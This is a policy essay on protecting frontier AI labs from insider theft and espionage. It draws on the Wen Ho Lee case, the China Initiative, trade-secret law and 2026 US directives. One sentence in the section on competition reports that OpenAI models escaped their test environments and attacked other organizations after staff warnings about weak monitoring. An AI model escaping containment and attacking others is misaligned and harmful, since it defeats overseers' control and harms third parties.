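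The sensitivity of the files is disputed. A senior Los Alamos official testified that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance". The Congressional Research Service's *China* notes that the information was not classified at the time. Both can be true, since the laboratory had provisionally labeled much of it as needing protection without formally deciding whether to classify it. Nobody has shown that Lee gave the tapes to anyone. The subcommittee thought the whole truth would probably never come out, because the government had lost its credibility and Lee had repeatedly lied to investigators.

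The FBI could have discovered the copying years earlier. *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, the opening chapter of the Attorney General's Review Team's Bellows report, concludes that agents could have searched Lee's work computer at any time from 1996 to 1998, and possibly in 1994. Lee had signed waivers in 1995 allowing monitoring, but an FBI lawyer advised that a search would need a special court order, and the Justice Department refused to apply for one. The investigators were looking for someone who had leaked a warhead design, and they didn't recognize how much Lee's access to weapons software mattered.

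They also let him keep that access, for fear that restricting it would alert him. In August 1997 the FBI's director told the Energy Department not to leave Lee in place just for the sake of the investigation. The department did nothing until December 1998. Throughout that time Lee could enter a vault holding 50,000 classified documents, and nobody monitored what he did. He made one of his most significant tapes in 1997, while he was the main suspect in an espionage case.

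This lesson applies even more strongly to AI labs, because an employee with access to model weights might copy them in minutes. A lab that wants to watch a suspect can first reduce his access without singling him out, for example by making his whole team reapply for permission to use the files.

### The charges, the plea and the apology

In December 1998 an Energy Department contractor gave Lee a polygraph test and wrongly reported that he had passed, which almost led the FBI to stop investigating. Lee later told investigators that the missing tapes were still in his office on the day of that test. The FBI tested him again in February. On March 7, 1999, agents questioned him harshly and made threatening references to electrocution. Los Alamos fired him the next day, and his name was in the press within hours.

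Agents found the copied files that month, but the government did not arrest Lee until December 10. A grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, including 39 under the Atomic Energy Act that carried a possible life sentence. Prosecutors persuaded Judge James Parker that Lee was too dangerous to release on bail, even under strict conditions. Lee spent months in solitary confinement, at first leaving it for only one hour a week to see his family.

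The following September, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of keeping national defense information without permission, and prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts. According to the US District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), he admitted using an unsecured computer to copy a file onto a tape that he knew he was not allowed to have outside his division's secure area. He also agreed to explain under oath what had happened to the tapes. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served.

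Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and 278 days in jail was not an unjust punishment. But he said the government had led him "astray" when it persuaded him to keep Lee in jail, and he apologized for the "unfair manner" of the detention. He could not understand why officials who had called Lee a grave danger to the nation were now releasing him with almost no restrictions. He added that the government had settled shortly before it would have had to show him many documents. According to a US Department of Justice transcript, Attorney General Janet Reno replied that she regretted the judge's view but had acted on the evidence and the law.

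### Whether ethnicity drove the choice

Bellows's team criticized almost every part of the inquiry but concluded that racism was not one of its problems. Lee's name had come up in June 1995, before the inquiry began, because of his contact with the subject of an earlier espionage investigation. He had visited China twice and met nuclear scientists there, and the FBI already had a preliminary inquiry open on him. The investigators had also collected files on everyone with the relevant access or travel, whatever their background. Of the 20 Livermore employees named in the report, nine were born in the United States and six in China.

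The Energy Department's June 1995 plan proposed starting with US citizens "of Chinese heritage", on the grounds that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese. Bellows's team replied that nobody had carried out this part of the plan, and that experienced FBI investigators shared the plan's view of Chinese recruiting.

Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, disagreed. He told a Senate hearing that the investigators had "a subtle bias" and that whenever they discussed Lee's motive, it came down to his ethnicity (Vrooman, 2000, *Statement of Robert S. Vrooman*). He added that the department had asked Los Alamos and Livermore for lists of Chinese-American employees and the programs they worked on, and that both labs had refused. Charles Washington, a former acting head of the department's counterintelligence office, had recommended closing the inquiry for lack of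 evidence. He swore that the official behind it had targeted Lee because of his race.

Neither man was a neutral witness. Vrooman had helped run security at the laboratory under suspicion, and Washington had sued the department over the conduct of the official he accused. Vrooman also thought that Lee had "much to answer for". The Senate subcommittee rejected the profiling claim too. In 2001 the Energy Department's inspector general found no bias against Asian staff at the laboratories. However, *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz, 2001) reported that the department's own task force had collected many complaints of bias.

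Bellows's team makes a good case that the investigators had reasons to look at Lee that would have applied to anybody. But the team mainly tested whether the investigators had left out people who were not Chinese. That test can't detect a weaker effect, in which investigators who expect a Chinese-American spy are more easily convinced by thin evidence against a Chinese-American suspect. The investigators suggested that Lee wanted to raise his standing with important people in China, but Bellows's team pointed out that this could be true of anyone who helped China. Lee's ethnicity may have made it easier for the investigators to accept that explanation without looking for a more specific one.

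### Qian Xuesen and Robert Oppenheimer

Lee had at least broken the rules. In the 1950s the government also drove out two leading scientists without showing that either had passed on a secret.

Qian Xuesen came from China to the United States in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the late 1930s, which he denied, and he lost his clearance. When he tried to go back to China, customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers locked him up for two weeks. The government ordered his deportation but then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him leave in 1955, during talks over American prisoners held in China.

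Qian went on to lead China's missile program. In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, Donovan (2026) blames his treatment for the United States' current strategic position. That probably overstates his role, since China also received missiles and training from the Soviet Union and would have pursued the technology without him. But officials clearly misjudged what made Qian valuable. Five years was enough to make his knowledge of particular rockets obsolete, but it had little effect on his ability to build a program. An AI lab that sidelines a researcher over a suspicion it can't support could make the same mistake. The lab's training methods may be out of date in two years, but a rival that hired the researcher would still gain a good researcher who resents the lab.

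Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission's charges against him mostly concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, whom the commission had known about when it cleared him in 1947. A new charge was that he had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb and had discouraged others from working on it. He had advised against the program in 1949 as chairman of the commission's own scientific advisory committee.

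A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case for almost a month. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers, and the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer used classified documents that the defense was not allowed to see. The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against him, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The commissioners upheld the result four to one, with Henry Smyth, author of the Smyth Report, dissenting. They based their decision on Oppenheimer's associations and character, and not on his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

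The commissioners' one legitimate concern was that Oppenheimer had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviets. They had known about that for years as well, but by 1954 his arguments against a weapon had made him enemies among powerful people who wanted it. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

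### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade secret theft and economic espionage. It also used the program to prosecute academics for hiding Chinese jobs or grants when they applied for federal money.

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled their own list from its website and court records. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both ordinary trade secret theft and theft for a foreign government. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where American courts could not reach them.

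The outcomes varied greatly with the kind of case:

| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yanjun Xu, Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal aircraft engine technology | Convicted in 2021; 20 years in prison |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about his part in a Chinese talent program | Convicted in 2021; six months of home confinement |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding ties to a Chinese university from NASA | Acquitted in 2021, after a first jury could not agree |
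| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Hiding Chinese ties in a grant application | Prosecutors dropped the case in 2022 |
| Feng Tao, University of Kansas chemist | Hiding a Chinese job | Convicted in 2022; judges later threw out every count |

Xu was a professional spy trying to obtain a specific technology. In the academics' cases, prosecutors usually had to argue about what a disclosure form required. Donovan, a former White House official for research security, agrees that nobody should get away with lying to a funder but notes that prosecutors struggled to prove in court that concealment was linked to espionage. Prosecutors had the same trouble with the espionage counts against Ding.

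The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced any decision, and that prosecutors had brought the grant cases out of real concern about national security. He said the Chinese government was a serious threat, but conceded that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

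A survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Xie and colleagues in 2023, suggests how much fear the prosecutions had caused. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. The survey reached respondents through an Asian American scholars' organization, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues. The pandemic and worsening relations with China probably also contributed to their fear.

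Far fewer people leave than consider leaving. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) reports that 83 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates from 2017 to 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. For earlier groups, the rate was 85 to 95 percent. These figures cover recent graduates, though, and a lab might lose more if a few senior people left.

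The initiative suggests that if an AI lab sets up a team to find spies from one country and judges it by the number of cases it opens, the team will probably find plenty of undeclared consulting jobs. Some of those deserve discipline, but treating them as espionage would use up investigators' time and teach staff to hide such jobs more carefully.

### Foreign researchers and the June 2026 directive

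AI labs depend on foreign talent at least as heavily as the Manhattan Project did. Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a July 2023 estimate. Just Security also cites a count of papers at leading AI conferences in which 38 percent of the researchers had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. No frontier lab publishes figures for its own staff.

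These numbers are larger than the share of staff affected by the deemed-export rule on sharing controlled technology with foreigners, because the rule doesn't cover foreign-born people who have become American citizens or permanent residents.

The rule usually applies to particular technology, but in June 2026 the government applied the same logic to entire models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

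The directive was far too broad as a defense against insiders. It treated a Canadian engineer who had worked at Anthropic for years the same way as an unknown user in a hostile country, and did nothing about American employees. Such a rule would have served the Manhattan Project badly. Four of the project's five best-known spies, Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer, were native-born Americans. A ban on foreigners would have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have kept out Peierls, Taylor and the rest of the British mission. A ban on everyone born abroad would also have excluded Fermi, Szilard and Segrè.

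### How much a passport tells an investigator

The best argument for paying attention to nationality is that the risks are unequal, because governments have more power over their own citizens. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A government can threaten an employee's parents, refuse to renew a passport or detain someone who visits home, and it can't easily do any of this to a person with no ties to the country. States also appeal to patriotism, as a Saudi royal allegedly did with Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged with bugging OpenAI.

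Suppose a lab has 6,000 employees, including 1,000 citizens of country X. Five of those citizens and five of the other 5,000 employees are thieves, so citizens of X are five times as likely to steal. Suppose also that six in ten thieves copy files without a work-related reason, and that one in 100 innocent employees does the same.

| Whom the lab investigates | People investigated | Thieves among them | Thieves missed |
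|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens of X | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 5 |
| Everyone with unexplained copying | 66 | 6 (9%) | 4 |
| Only citizens of X with unexplained copying | 13 | 3 (23%) | 7 |

Nationality is some evidence here, since someone from X who copied files is more likely to be a thief than someone else who did. But investigating everyone who copied files catches more thieves than investigating every citizen of X, with about a fifteenth of the work. Investigating only the copiers from X shortens the list from 66 people to 13 but misses half of the thieves on it. A lab can review 66 people's records, so it gains little from the shorter list.

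The figures are assumptions, and nobody has good data to replace them. Washington swore in 2000 that he knew of no evidence that Chinese-Americans were more likely to spy than other Americans. If thieves' conduct gave almost no sign of their theft, nationality would look relatively more useful, but the overwhelming majority of people it flagged would still be innocent.

Real cases often leave such traces. The US Department of Justice accuses a group of Silicon Valley engineers of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors allege that two of them, a couple, photographed hundreds of screens of confidential information over several months, and that one took about 24 more pictures the night before they flew to Iran. Many people travel to Iran to visit their families, but the photographs would be suspicious whatever the destination.

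After Alfozan's arrest in October 2026, Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, saw the FBI's speed and openness as a sign of how much was at stake for the government and the labs. People who want foreign staff watched more closely can now cite the case, although OpenAI's best leads, the recorder and the camera footage, had nothing to do with Alfozan's nationality.

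Foreign ties are more clearly useful once there is a suspect, because they affect how likely that person is to flee. Combs (2026), in *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'*, reported that the government called Alfozan a flight risk. The plane tickets the judge cited are a much better basis for detention than the predictions that kept Lee in jail.

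Labs can reduce the danger to employees with family abroad by making it safe to report pressure from a foreign government. Coercion works best when the victim thinks that telling his employer would end his career. If a lab fires someone who reports a threat against his mother, the next employee who is threatened will keep quiet, and the foreign government will have more power over him. When an employee reports a threat, the lab can instead move him off the most sensitive work for a time, keep his pay and status unchanged, and help him contact the authorities.

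### Staff who criticize the lab openly

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture broken. No one publicly alleged theft in either case.

The nuclear record gives managers little reason to infer that someone who writes such a statement is disloyal and therefore a risk. Hall and Fuchs did not campaign against American policy while they were spying, because they wanted to avoid attention. Oppenheimer argued his case through official channels and became a target of suspicion, although Soviet intelligence had found no way to recruit him.

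Critics can steal too, and someone who believes the lab is dangerous might feel justified in taking documents. The lab's routine review of what departing staff copied should treat critics like everyone else. If the review finds thousands of unexplained downloads, the lab should investigate them, but a critical resignation letter doesn't make them more serious. If the review finds nothing, the lab should close the matter.

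Some cases are harder, such as when an employee gives a journalist an internal safety report. This breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it may expose something the public needs to know, and the law protects some such disclosures. It also differs from giving a competitor a training method, and a lab that calls both espionage will lose the trust of the colleagues most likely to notice a real theft. Executives embarrassed by the report should have no part in deciding what happens to the employee.

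### An inquiry that keeps other suspects in view

Very little about the Lee inquiry was specific to nuclear weapons, so its lessons apply almost unchanged to AI labs. Most of its mistakes would have been easy to spot if investigators had written down their reasons and someone outside the inquiry had read them.

| Step | What the investigator records | What happened in the Lee case |
|---|---|---|
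| Define the loss | What is missing, how the lab knows, and what it is only assuming; a technical expert signs this | Officials misdescribed the experts' finding |
| List everyone with access | Staff, former staff, contractors, suppliers, automated accounts and AI agents | Investigators never examined several sites |
| Narrow the list | The same tests for every name, and a reason for each person removed | A suspect and a whole laboratory dropped out without good reason |
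| Protect what is left | Which access the lab reduced, when, and how it avoided alerting anyone | Lee kept his access for more than two years |
| Test other explanations | What would clear the main suspect, and whether anyone has looked for it | The FBI opened no other full investigation |
| Get an outside review | The view of someone who did not choose the suspect | Nobody at the FBI questioned the report until December 1998 |
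| Close the case | Which records the investigator checked, and what would reopen it | The report was marked "closed" with most of the work undone |

The last step might also have led Google's investigator to Ding's earlier uploads.

Investigators can guard against bias by identifying suspects only by employee number for as long as possible. Whoever narrows the list of suspects doesn't need to know their names, birthplaces or opinions. When a name becomes necessary, the reviewer can ask whether the same records would have justified the same step against an employee from another country, or one who had never criticized the company. If not, the lab needs more evidence before it goes further.

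The lab should also share the suspect's name only with the few people working on the case. Vrooman believed that leaking Lee's name had harmed Lee and ruined the investigation. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over the leaks.

Suppose a competitor releases a model that seems to use a lab's unpublished training method. A manager immediately names as a suspect a researcher who comes from the competitor's country and has just resigned in protest. The investigator first asks two scientists whether the competitor could have found the method independently, and they think it is possible but unlikely. Access records show that 300 people and 25 automated accounts could open the method's description, and that 18 of them downloaded the detailed settings. Fifteen had a task that explains the download. The other three are an automated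 account that nobody recognizes, an engineer who grew up near the office, and the researcher. The investigator looks into all three, starting with the account because whoever controls it may still be copying files.

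## What private companies can do and what needs the state

A lab's investigators can read the company's own records, but they can't search a suspect's home, tap the suspect's phone or stop the suspect at the airport. The nuclear programs belonged to governments that could do all three. Much of the security that outsiders urge labs to copy relied on such powers, so a lab has to know which measures it can take itself and which it can only ask the government to take.

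### What stood behind nuclear secrecy

The US government owned the Manhattan Project's main sites, and contractors ran them. The University of California managed Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont ran Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. DuPont sold no plutonium to anyone else, so it lost no customers by following the Army's security rules.

The Army also censored the mail at Los Alamos. American scientists had no rival employer to join, whereas an unhappy researcher at an AI lab can go to a competitor. The physicist Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely because he objected to Groves's security rules. He then worked part time on separating uranium at Berkeley, which was also part of the Manhattan Project.

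The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. It also created a category of secrets called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 version of the act, which is still in force, Restricted Data covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it. Such data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. Outside the nuclear field, the government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had made for it. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data in order to harm the United States or help another country can go to prison for life.

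The category probably did little to stop spies. The Act took effect in January 1947, after Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer had left the bomb program, and Fuchs continued spying in Britain, where the Act did not apply. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee under it but dropped those counts.

Its best-known test came in 1979, when the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other people published similar material. No higher court decided whether the government can keep a private person's own ideas secret.

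Congress could define the weights of particular AI models fairly precisely, because they are files. Training methods would be much harder to define, since universities and companies around the world use the same mathematics. A law that made these methods secret from the moment of discovery, as the Restricted Data rules do for nuclear weapons information, would turn ordinary research into a crime, and it would not bind a foreign lab that found them independently. Restricted Data is therefore a misleading model for protecting training methods, although a narrow law against taking weights might work.

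| What stood behind nuclear secrecy | A frontier lab's position | What the lab can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Government ownership, with contractors running the sites | Private owners, and often computers rented from other companies | Its own access rules and contracts |
| Restricted Data, with up to life in prison for passing it on | No power to classify anything | Trade-secret law, with up to 15 years in prison for theft meant to benefit a foreign government and 10 for other theft |
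| Censored mail | Opening an employee's private mail is a crime | Monitoring of company accounts and devices |
| No rival employer | Several rivals, often ready to pay more | Pay, unvested shares and work that people want to do |
| No customers | Sells access to the model it is guarding | Limits on suspicious accounts, and weights kept apart from the systems that customers reach |

### Trade secrets and staff who leave

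American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A lab can sue a thief for damages, ask a judge to bar the thief from using the stolen information, and report the theft to federal prosecutors.

Trade secret law gives much narrower protection than Restricted Data status. A rival may use a lab's method if it discovers the method independently or works it out from a product it obtained honestly. If the lab leaves a method where thousands of people can read it, a defendant can argue that the lab did not take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The heaviest penalties require proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government, and a judge overturned Linwei Ding's espionage convictions on that point.

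Trade-secret law does little to stop honest employees from taking what they remember to a competitor. California voids nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and since 2024 it has applied this rule regardless of where the employee signed. Its courts also refuse to block a move merely because the new job would tempt someone to use old secrets. The temporary order against former xAI engineer Xuechen Li followed an allegation that he had copied files, not just his move to OpenAI.

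Labs can't solve this by promising not to hire each other's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies end agreements not to recruit each other's employees, and Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by the workers.

These rules weaken Aschenbrenner's comparison with quantitative trading firms. Many of those firms operate in New York, Chicago or London, where they can pay a departing trader to stay out of the industry for a year or more while the secrets he knows go out of date. Google DeepMind has reportedly done the same with some of its staff in Britain. A lab can offer its Californian staff a paid break but can't require them to take it.

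Free movement also has security advantages. Researchers who think their employer is careless can leave and say so, as several did in 2026, which gives a lab that wants to keep them some reason to listen. Condon, by contrast, had little choice but to return to a different part of the organization he had objected to.

### Whether competition weakens security

A company that is racing others may put off security work that slows it down. Reuters' November 2026 report on OpenAI, carried by AsiaOne, is the most direct evidence of this. The five people it cited said employees had argued to top executives and the board that controls were so lax that foreign governments could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some employees came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

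Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, describes emails in which two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring and securing its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. The emails were about misbehaving models rather than spies, but pressure to release on time can lead a company to neglect both risks.

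OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security program "doing its job". Those actions include moving a quarter of its production engineers to security in August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced in November that outside researchers would join a new security effort.

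The reassignment is a serious commitment, and DePue had left before it happened. It also suggests that OpenAI could have moved engineers earlier and chose not to. Reuters' sources were anonymous and may include people with grievances, so their account is better evidence of what employees believed than of executives' reasons. Most other labs have not had comparable reporting, and OpenAI may be no worse than they are.

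Investors add to the pressure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A lab's shareholders would bear only part of the loss from a theft.

A made-up example shows why that matters. Suppose strict security would cut the yearly chance that a lab's model weights are stolen from 10 percent to 4 percent, but would cost the lab $1 billion a year in delays. Suppose also that a theft would cost the lab $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion.

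- The lab saves 6 percent of $5 billion, or $300 million a year. It loses money by being careful.
- Society as a whole saves 6 percent of $55 billion, or $3.3 billion a year, which is well worth the cost.
- If $800 million of the delay cost comes from customers moving to faster rivals, a rule that slowed every lab equally would leave each with a cost of only $200 million. Even the lab would then come out ahead.

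The last result fails if customers move to foreign labs that the rule does not cover. The numbers are assumptions. Even a sensible manager would underspend on security if they counted only the company's own losses.

### What NSPM-11 offers

In June 2026 President Trump signed a directive on AI and national security, known as NSPM-11. Most of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), as the document is titled, concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. One paragraph tells several agencies, working through the NSA's AI Security Center, to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. It lists the help that these may include:

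- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which a team plays the attacker
- help with vetting staff
- research on security that companies could not do alone
- better physical and computer security at data centers
- technical support like that given to defense contractors

The state can provide several things that labs cannot get elsewhere. A lab can ask a candidate about foreign contacts, but only an intelligence agency can compare the answer with secret files. An agency may also know which recruiters work for a foreign service, or which kinds of network equipment another state has learned to tamper with.

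The memo only offers help, so a lab can accept the briefings and turn down the vetting. It provides no new money and gives companies no enforceable right to the help. Agencies may also withhold a warning to protect its source, much as Oscar Seborer's name stayed in classified files for decades.

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026, and public accounts don't show whether the agencies met the deadline or which labs took part. Some work is clearly under way. In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency warned about Chinese attempts to copy American models by distillation, which they called "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). On December 8 the NSA said it was working with the labs because foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people"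 (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement did not mention vetting or describe specific help. The memo also called for a classified annex, so more may have happened than is public.

A separate executive order, signed three days before NSPM-11, invites companies to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The program mainly tests what a model could do in a cyberattack and does not set standards for guarding the weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the program could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Labs should treat government testers as carefully as any other evaluators, because they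 are also outsiders with access.

### When voluntary help becomes pressure

The government has sometimes gone beyond offering help. It had already shown in June that it could force a lab to withdraw a model, through a short-lived export directive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It's unclear whether all of them did.

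If the report is right, officials responded to weak security by asking labs not to produce results that would need protecting. This may be sensible for a few exceptionally dangerous results, since nobody can steal work that doesn't exist. It is a poor general policy, because a rival may do the work anyway, and the defenders would then know less about the danger.

Officials are considering stronger measures. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA might require government clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and a first look at important findings. These requirements would be the closest thing yet to Restricted Data for AI research. The NSA would probably need a contract, an export rule or a new law to impose them, because it has no general power to classify a company's own mathematics. *AI encryption research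 spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large companies and independent experts thought such controls would harm national security. The NSA denied that it was slowing down technology.

VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A lab whose models face that review may find it hard to refuse an officially voluntary request. Outsiders can't judge whether the agency is using its influence to improve protection against theft.

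### The September 2026 accord

Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed. The accord adds no specific duty to protect models from theft.

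The first layer's mention of cybersecurity refers to the danger that a model will help hackers or break into systems itself. None of the layers, as Mascellino describes them, covers spies, staff vetting or stolen weights. The accord also creates no legal requirements. According to Basu, Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

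The companies could still use its structure for security. An outside auditor who already visits the lab could check who can read the weights, and a board committee could hear from the security team without executives filtering the message. A committee with a duty to follow up on employees' worries would have helped the OpenAI employees who took theirs to the board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add theft to the agenda without waiting for Congress.

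### Company-run security with state help

Under the present arrangement, each lab protects itself and the government helps those that ask. Work can start immediately, and most tasks go to whoever knows most about them. Each lab understands its own code and can restrict access, slow outgoing data and keep logs without anyone's permission, while government agencies understand foreign spies. Researchers also keep their employers, colleagues and freedom to leave.

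Nobody outside a company can make it adopt burdensome security measures. In the worked example, free threat intelligence would make strict security more effective but would not speed up a careful lab relative to its rivals. The lab could truthfully announce a partnership with the NSA while hundreds of people still had access they did not need.

### Binding security rules

A law could require every lab above a certain capability level to meet the same standard. This would address the incentive problem, because a careful lab would no longer fall behind its domestic rivals. The Congressional Research Service asked whether Congress should replace voluntary engagement with federal requirements for testing models before release. It also mentioned a draft bill that would cover security testing.

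The nuclear power industry is a better precedent here than Los Alamos. Private companies own most American nuclear power plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies what kind of attackers they must be able to stop, including attackers with inside help. Staff with unescorted access go through background checks, psychological assessments and drug tests. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tests each plant's defenses.

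An equivalent rule for AI could use RAND's levels to specify which attackers a lab must be able to stop, and let the lab choose its defenses. Inspectors could put a worthless file the size of a model on a protected server and ask a trained team to steal it, with some members using ordinary employee accounts. This test would reveal more about the lab's security than a certificate would, and the lab would not have to publish its methods.

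Rules can also add paperwork without improving security. Los Alamos had detailed rules when Jessica Quintana took classified pages home, but it had hardly anyone to check that people followed them. In 2007, after the material had left, the Energy Department proposed fining the University of California $3 million over the failures. An AI regulator would need experts whom the labs are also trying to hire, and a standard written for this year's models could be out of date before it took effect. Rules about weights would probably last longer than rules about training methods, because the weights will need guarding however the lab trains the model.

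### A state-run project

The most ambitious proposal is to bring frontier AI into a government project like the one at Los Alamos. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people. Aschenbrenner expected the state to take over frontier AI development.

Their best argument is the strength of the attacker. AI Frontiers described top spy agencies with more than a thousand people, who could recruit staff at every level of a lab while tampering with its hardware and measuring its power use to learn about its models. A government has the guards, clearances and counterintelligence officers to oppose such an operation, and it can build sites with no outside connection. Merging the labs would also end the race between them and leave few domestic rivals to which researchers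 might take their knowledge.

Many of those researchers might not come. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. AI Frontiers added that it might be impossible to vet many candidates from China. American clearances normally go only to citizens, so a project under today's rules could be stricter about nationality than the Manhattan Project, in which Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942 while still an Italian citizen.

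A state-run project would also concentrate power. In July 1945, seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition went through Groves's organization and did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. A government that controlled the only frontier models could also keep objections inside the project, and there would be no competing lab that could refuse to help. NSPM-11 already states that no supplier should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. There are good military reasons for this, but it removes one of the few checks a private company might provide.

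The project might provoke the attacks it was meant to withstand. AI Frontiers argued that rivals would feel justified in almost any effort to infiltrate it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China could respond to an American crash program with sabotage.

State control does not keep spies out either. At least five Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project. Supporters of a state-run project can fairly say that it would look harder for disloyal staff than Groves did. But agencies that specialized in secrecy also had insiders who disclosed secrets, including Weisband at Arlington Hall and Snowden at the NSA.

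For most frontier work, binding rules for securing model weights, combined with government help on vetting and foreign threats, look better than a state takeover. The case for state control is stronger for a single model that could automate AI research, if its theft would be bad enough to justify the delay that state control would cause. The government could guard a sealed site for that model while the lab's own staff ran it. Congress would need its own inspectors there, since neither the lab nor the agency guarding the site would want to report its own failures. The site would also need its own access limits and alarms.
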